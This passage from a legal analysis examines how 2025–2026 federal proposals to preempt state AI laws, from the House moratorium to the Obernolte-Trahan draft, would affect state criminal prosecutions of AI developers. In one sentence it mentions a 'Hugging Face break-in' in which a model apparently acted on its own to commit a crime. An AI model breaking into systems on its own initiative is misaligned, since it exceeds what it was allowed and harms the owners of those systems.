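Both versions regulate AI models, so the moratorium would block both unless an exception applied. Neither fits paragraph (A), because the rule isn't meant to help companies deploy AI and it imposes a duty on AI alone. Only the misdemeanor version fits paragraph (B). The state could therefore enforce the $500 fine but not the $1 million penalty. Developers would still have to run the same tests and publish the same results.

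The state might also put the criminal and civil penalties in one section. It could then argue that because the section carried a criminal penalty, the exception covered all of it, including suits for the $1 million civil penalty. The developer would reply that "to the extent that" preserved only criminal enforcement. The developer's reading fits the committee's stated reasons better, but the wording allows either. If courts had accepted the state's reading, adding a token criminal fine could have exempted almost any civil AI law from the moratorium.

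The exception would have divided existing laws in the same way. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could not have enforced civil laws on election deepfakes. Her examples included an Arizona law with a civil penalty for deceptive fakes of candidates. Alabama could have kept enforcing its law on deceptive AI-generated election media, because breaking that law is a misdemeanor.

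The moratorium would also have blocked the main duties in the frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed, because those laws use civil penalties. Prosecutors could still have charged an executive with lying in a report to a state agency, but the state could not have required the company to file it. But if Tennessee had enacted its proposed felony of training a chatbot to provide emotional support, the moratorium would have let the state enforce it.

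### Did states write crimes to escape preemption?

The bill's wording gave states an incentive to create AI crimes, but there is no evidence that any legislator acted on it. They also had little time to do so, because the Senate published a version without the exception two weeks after the House vote. Tennessee's felony bill dates from December 2025, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, so its sponsors could not have been relying on the exception.

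Commentators discussed other ways for states to keep their rules. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, advised states to write laws that applied to all technologies. Jake Karr of New York University, who opposed it, also thought states would do better not to single out AI, according to *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025). Frazier and Thierer's list of the bill's exceptions, last updated on June 3, left out the one for crimes.

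If the exception had become law, some states would probably have used it. But criminal cases are harder to prove than civil ones, and enforcement might have passed from the attorney general's consumer lawyers to busy local prosecutors. A legislature might still have accepted those drawbacks for a disclosure rule, because most large companies would have obeyed it to avoid risking a conviction.

### Laws that apply to everyone

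Supporters of the moratorium said it was aimed only at laws about AI. Forty state attorneys general had asked Congress to reject it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft it, called claims by the attorneys general unfounded and said states could still enforce traditional consumer protection laws, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, told Hendrix that judges would only have to ask whether a law singled out AI.

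Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed because paragraph (A) joined its three conditions with "and". Read literally, the paragraph let a law survive only if it met all three. The law's main purpose had to be to remove obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption, any requirements it placed on AI had to come from federal law or apply equally to comparable technology, and any fees had to be reasonable. A ban on deceptive advertising applies to everyone, but it would fail the first condition because its purpose is not to promote AI.

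Venzke read paragraph (A) correctly, but a law needed an exception only if the moratorium's main clause covered it. Obernolte argued more persuasively that a ban on deceptive advertising does not regulate AI. Venzke answered that a speed limit regulates trucks even though it doesn't single them out. Judges could reasonably have accepted either view, but they might have preferred Obernolte's narrower one because courts presume that Congress does not lightly displace the states' police powers.

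The exception for crimes made this dispute less important for prosecutors. After the bus-station attack, the state could have charged the developer with manslaughter whichever side was right, because manslaughter carries a criminal penalty. The exception did not cover a negligence suit by the victims' families, so if Venzke was right, the moratorium might have blocked it.

### The Senate drops the exception

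Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on June 5 that would have required states to pause their AI laws for ten years to receive money from a federal broadband program. He made this change partly to satisfy the Senate's rules for reconciliation bills, according to *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025). One of those rules, the Byrd rule, keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget unless 60 senators vote to waive it.

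Critics argued over how much money was at stake. Cruz's version added $500 million to the program, but Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thought the condition probably applied to the program's full $42.5 billion. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), she also wrote that she thought the June 5 text would have bound every state, whether or not it took the money. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) instead reads that text as a condition on funding.

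The new version also left out the exception for crimes. The civil rights lawyer David Brody warned in *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues* (2025) that states would be unable to prosecute fraud, theft or scams committed through a computer. The bill's definition of an AI system covered any software that used AI even in part, and the exception for general laws still had the "and" that Venzke had criticized. Brody suggested that a swindler could escape state law by using an AI program as part of the fraud.

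Brody's warning was too strong for general crimes such as fraud. A fraud statute punishes a person for lying to get money, and a judge would probably have doubted that Congress meant to protect people who used chatbots to do it. But the danger was real for criminal laws that specifically mention AI. Alvarez gave the example of a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The House version would have preserved prosecutions under that law, while the Senate version might have blocked them.

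On June 25, the day Brody's article appeared, Cruz's office released a revised text with "or" between the two exceptions. Brody added a note saying that states could now apparently enforce general laws, including criminal ones, but not laws aimed specifically at technology. The revision protected general laws, as the moratorium's supporters had promised, but not most laws that create AI-specific crimes.

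The table compares the three versions. For the Senate versions, it assumes that the state accepted the broadband money.

| State law | House, May 22 | Senate, June 5 | Senate, June 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter charge against a developer | Allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed |
| Victims' negligence suit | Disputed | Disputed | Probably allowed |
| Alabama's misdemeanor for deceptive AI election media | Allowed | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
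| Arizona's civil penalty for election deepfakes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A felony like the one proposed in Tennessee | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

### The 99 to 1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium endangered her state's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and named several kinds of law states could keep, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness.

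But the laws on that list could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the compromise probably would not have saved it. Arnold and Bullock had the same doubt about laws on abuse material. A crime that covers only AI-generated images burdens only AI, so a defendant could have used the compromise to challenge the prosecution. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to be able to sue to stop a state from enforcing a law against them.

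The compromise collapsed within two days. Blackburn joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium but later promised to revive the idea. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, attributed its defeat to how its drafters had adapted it to the reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous support for state AI laws.

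### Is "criminal" the right line?

An exception for crimes has some advantages. Punishing crime is one of the states' oldest powers, and judges can usually tell from a statute whether its penalty is criminal. The exception would have protected prosecutions for fraud and child abuse without listing each statute. Prosecutors would also have had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which might have kept the number of cases low.

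The moratorium's supporters wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state, but criminal rules can also differ from state to state. A developer would have to obey 50 different disclosure rules whether the penalty was a civil payment or a misdemeanor fine. The exception for criminal penalties would also have let states use their harshest penalties against developers but not milder ones. A state that wanted to require safety reports would have had to make it a crime not to file them.

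An exception for generally applicable laws fits the supporters' aim better than one for criminal penalties. It lets states keep prosecuting manslaughter and fraud but stops them from enforcing special rules for AI, even if they make those rules criminal. However, it is hard to decide which laws are generally applicable. The moratorium's test was whether a law treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions", but Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Hendrix that some uses of AI, such as realistic deepfakes, have no comparable alternative.

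Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, may have misapplied the test. They suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could instead write a rule for all automated decision-making systems. But the moratorium protected automated decision systems as well as AI, so it might have blocked that rule too.

General applicability is still the better basis for deciding which laws states keep, provided that Congress also preserves specific AI crimes such as making abuse images. But this test would make it harder for states to punish an executive who releases a model despite a clear warning that it will help people kill. A state would have to write that crime to cover dangerous products of every kind, and carmakers and drug companies would probably fight it.

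## Federal plans since December 2025 and which state crimes would survive them

In early December 2025, House leaders gave up on adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. On December 11, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold money from states that had them, and draft a preemption bill. A year later Congress had still not passed such a bill, so federal AI policy had not displaced any state crime. Most of the federal plans would still allow murder and manslaughter charges, but one clause in a White House proposal might protect developers from both.

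### What a president can do alone

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of keeping regulation light. The task force may argue that a state law improperly regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. Each argument depends on the Constitution or a federal statute, so a judge cannot strike down a state law just because it conflicts with the president's policy.

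In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a president's attempt to override state criminal law by memorandum. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him that a treaty let him contact his consulate. In 2004 an international court ruled that the United States had to review such cases, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Court held that the international ruling did not bind state courts and that Bush could not make it binding on his own. Trump's order has less legal support than Bush's memorandum did, because it rests on a policy rather than a treaty.

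The order also told two federal agencies to look for ways to preempt state law with their existing powers. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. But an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it, and neither AI reporting nor deceptive practices has much to do with homicide.

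Withholding federal money may be more effective. The order directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. It told other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such a law while it received the money. A state that accepted could keep an AI crime in its code but not prosecute anyone for it. A governor probably could not make that promise on behalf of independently elected prosecutors.

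### Colorado's law in court

The order criticized one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 statute on algorithmic discrimination, and claimed it might force models to produce false results. The statute required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the statute violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislators replaced it with a narrower law in May, before any judge had decided whether the original was constitutional.

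The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without winning a precedent. Its equal-protection argument would not work against a manslaughter statute, because such a statute treats every defendant alike. The task force could challenge a special AI crime like the one Tennessee considered with the same free-speech and interstate-commerce arguments that developers would make.

The task force might also be able to sue when a developer could not. Under *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal judges normally refuse to stop a state prosecution that has already begun, so an indicted developer would have to argue preemption in state court. Some federal appeals courts have declined to apply that rule when the United States is the plaintiff.

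### Keeping federal promises

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

A state could convict the developer in the bus-station case of manslaughter even if the developer had signed the Accord, hired its auditor on time and passed the audit. A company's promise to the president is not federal law, so it does not override state statutes under the Supremacy Clause. The Supreme Court has let some presidential agreements with foreign governments override state law, but the Accord is an agreement with companies.

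The developer might try to move the case to federal court under a statute that protects people who act under federal officers. Philip Morris tried this when smokers sued it in Arkansas over its advertising, arguing that federal regulators had closely supervised how it tested cigarettes. In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously held that following federal rules, however detailed, is not acting under a federal officer. A company that follows voluntary commitments has an even weaker claim.

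The developer could also argue that it relied on official approval. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had a right to refuse. But those were Ohio officials describing Ohio law, and an auditor or federal official who was satisfied with a model would not have made any promise on behalf of Florida's prosecutors.

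The Accord would matter mostly as evidence. A clean audit would help executives deny that they had consciously disregarded a risk. But if a safety team forwarded the testers' memo to the chief executive, there would be a record that she had received it, which is what a prosecutor would most want to prove.

### The third-party conduct clause

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative plan that the order had called for. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Under its recommendations, states could not regulate AI development or "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). But it also asks Congress to preserve the states' "traditional police powers" and their generally applicable laws,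 such as those against fraud.

These two promises conflict in Florida's investigation of OpenAI. The state's accomplice statute is a general law that covers anyone who helps with any crime. But if Florida used it to convict OpenAI of murder, the state would be penalizing a developer after a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model.

Florida could argue that an accomplice is punished for her own help and intent, so the penalty is not "for" the gunman's conduct. OpenAI would reply that an accomplice is guilty only because someone else committed or attempted a crime, and that Florida's statute treats her as if she had committed it herself. OpenAI's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. But it would also stop a state from punishing a developer that deliberately coached a murderer, and judges would be reluctant to believe that Congress wanted that.

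A manslaughter charge would be easier for Florida to defend because it concerns the developer's own recklessness. But the clause might block this charge too, because the deaths would still result from a user's crime. A prosecution for lying about safety tests would almost certainly survive, since the lie would be the developer's own.

The clause would protect a developer less when its model acted on its own. In the Hugging Face break-in, no third party used OpenAI's models to commit a crime, so the clause would have no third-party conduct to cover.

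Section 230 may already protect the deployer of the study app, but probably not the developer. The new clause would protect developers, so the two laws together could leave a state unable to prosecute either company over the bus-station attack, no matter how much their managers knew.

### The shield for gun makers

Congress has protected an industry from liability for its customers' crimes before. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks many lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their products. It applies to civil and administrative proceedings, including those states bring for fines, but not to criminal prosecutions.

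The act also has exceptions. Victims can sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation helped cause their injuries. They can also sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was likely to misuse it. Mexico relied on the first exception in its unsuccessful *Smith & Wesson* suit.

The White House clause has no such limits. "Penalize" could include a criminal sentence as well as a civil penalty, and the clause does not distinguish between a developer that knew about a planned attack and one that did not. If Congress copied the gun law instead, Florida could continue its criminal investigation, but parts of its civil suit against OpenAI might be barred. That result would be odd, because the state would lose the milder remedy and keep the harsher one, as it would have under the House moratorium of 2025.

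### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had helped draft that moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more precise plan in June 2026. Their 269-page discussion draft would preempt certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

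Section 121 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. States would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and any law on activities "upon or after" deployment.

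Unlike the House moratorium, the draft has no exception for criminal penalties, so a state could not save a rule from preemption by making violations a crime. Preemption depends on whether the rule singles out AI development. Tennessee's original felony did, because it punished the training itself, while Florida's accomplice and manslaughter statutes do not. A crime limited to retraining a model already in use would probably still be preempted, since the draft treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of a new one.

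The narrow crime that most of the arguments support, in which an executive releases a model despite a specific warning, involves both development and deployment. Deciding that the model is safe enough is development, while releasing it is deployment. A state law that punished executives for approving a dangerous model might therefore not survive, but one that punished them for offering the model to residents probably would. A state could not, however, enforce a special duty to test models before release.

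The draft could also preempt a law that its sponsors want to preserve. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists laws against child sexual abuse material among the general laws that states would keep. But Tennessee makes it a felony to produce, as well as distribute, software specifically designed to create AI-generated abuse material. A defendant who had trained such a model but not released it could argue that the ban on production regulates AI development. The sponsors could prevent this by stating the exception in the bill.

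Commentators disagree about how much state law the draft would preempt. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the preemption "sweeping", while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that it is extremely narrow. For criminal law, the second view is more accurate, because few state crimes concern model training. The laws that Trahan's office expects the draft to preempt are California's rules on publishing summaries of training data and part of its rules on watermarking AI-generated content.

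Even so, judges would have to decide which laws count as generally applicable. The Institute for Law & AI found no cases that help much in interpreting the phrase for AI, and expects courts to reach different conclusions. A homicide statute would easily qualify. A new Florida crime covering chatbots and social media would be harder to classify, though the state could also defend it as a law on products already in use.

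### Penalties, executives and false reports under the draft

The draft would create a federal version of state frontier laws such as SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. Trahan's office describes this as federalizing the California, New York and Illinois laws. The text is less clear about whether it would displace those laws. It would probably preempt SB 53's rules on planning and testing, but California could argue that its rules on release reports and later incidents concern deployment.

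The federal penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 60 days could owe up to $60 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the delay as one violation. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the federal penalty. The penalties apply to developers, and the draft creates no crime for executives. Its criminal provisions concern people who use AI to commit fraud or impersonate officials, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

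The draft would change who can prosecute an executive for lying in a risk report. If New York could no longer require risk summaries, an executive would send her report to a federal center instead, and a deliberate lie in it would be mainly a matter for federal prosecutors. If New York's attorney general had opted in to receive the report, state prosecutors might argue that the executive had also deceived the state.

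A licensed auditor would be immune from claims for loss if a model it had examined caused a catastrophe, unless someone proved willful misconduct. This immunity seems to cover only civil suits, so an auditor who faked an audit could probably still face criminal charges.

Preemption would begin when the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. When preemption ended after three years, a state could pass a new criminal law on training, but the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent it from punishing training that had been lawful during those years.

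### The Senate talks and two other bills

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would go further in regulating developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' account of the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but by mid-September the negotiators had not published text specifying which ones. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but expected difficult negotiations.

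A federal power to block models could limit state prosecutions even without an express override. If officials examined the model in the bus-station case and chose not to block it, the developer would argue that a manslaughter charge contradicted their decision. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) suggests that this argument would often fail. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, and Mercury Marine claimed that this decision protected it from a suit over a woman killed by a propeller. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because deciding not to require a safety device is different from deciding that states may not require it. The developer would have a better argument if federal officials had formally approved the model after weighing the same danger.

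Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas, but would expressly preserve generally applicable law, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The bill would therefore displace SB 53 but still allow a prosecution over a campus shooting under ordinary criminal law.

On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws and would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Until it does, the published version is not a reliable guide to which state crimes would survive.

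### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption worry most that companies will have to follow conflicting laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China and do little for consumers.

This argument is strong against crimes concerning training, because the strictest state would in practice set the rule for the whole country. Tennessee's original felony would have affected how chatbots comfort widows in Oregon, whose legislators never voted on it. California requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. A developer could perhaps have obeyed both states by making its chatbot give the referral coldly, but this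 would not have benefited residents of either state.

The argument is weak against ordinary homicide statutes. Every state already punishes people who recklessly cause death, and the differences between their definitions do not force a company to redesign its products. Car and drug makers have long sold nationally under the same fifty sets of criminal laws.

A national rule also has the practical advantage that a specialized federal agency would understand frontier models better than most county prosecutors. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would authorize $100 million a year for the federal center that evaluates AI, up from about $15 million, according to Trahan's office. But the center would regulate companies and would not prosecute them. To replace state criminal law with federal expertise, Congress would have to create a federal crime and find prosecutors willing to charge it.

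The best argument for state power is that federal officials may decide not to act. Trahan's office uses a version of this argument to defend joint enforcement, which it says would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The same reasoning supports leaving states free to prosecute, despite the risk of politically motivated cases.

Letting states keep their general criminal laws while setting the rules on AI training nationally would give each side most of what it has good arguments for. The Obernolte-Trahan draft comes close to this, but the White House clause would restrict even homicide prosecutions, where the argument against a patchwork of state laws is weakest.

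### After the midterm elections

On November 19, 2026, two weeks after the elections, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a bipartisan outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The House plans from that month would instead make federal rules a minimum and let states keep stronger ones, much as judges read the federal workplace safety law in the Chicago Magnet Wire and Pymm cases.

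Democrats have also proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That would strengthen civil liability rather than criminal law, but it is hard to reconcile with a clause that shields developers from liability for their users' crimes.

None of these plans had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption will probably require support from both parties. Florida's legislature meets in March and could create the crime Uthmeier proposed before Congress decides whether states may do so.

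The table shows how each federal plan would affect four state measures, assuming that Congress enacted the plan as described. "Survives" means only that the plan would not preempt the measure. The measure could still violate the First Amendment, and a prosecutor would have to prove the crime.

| Federal plan | Florida's accomplice statute | Florida's proposed chatbot crime | Tennessee's bill as introduced | California's SB 53 |
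|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order and the Accord | Survives: neither can preempt a statute | Survives, but the task force could sue | Survives, but the task force could sue | Survives, but the task force could sue |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Unclear: it is a general law, but the third-party clause may block its use | Falls if a user committed the crime; unclear if the AI acted alone | Falls: it regulates AI development | Falls: it regulates how developers test and manage models |
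| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Survives: it is a general law | Survives if it punishes offering a product, not training one | Falls: the crime consists of training | Unclear: planning and testing rules probably fall, but some reporting rules may not |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear: no published text covers or exempts general crimes | Unclear: it singles out AI, but not for catastrophic risks | Unclear, for the same reason | Falls if the override covers state rules on catastrophic risk |
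| Blackburn's bill | Survives: the bill preserves general laws | Survives in ordinary cases, which are not catastrophes | Survives: most of it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk | Falls: it regulates catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Unclear: Anthropic plans to rewrite the override | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason | Unclear, for the same reason |
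| House plans, November 2026 | Survives: federal rules would be a minimum | Survives if it is stronger than the federal rule | Survives if it is stronger than the federal rule | Survives where it is stronger than the federal rule |
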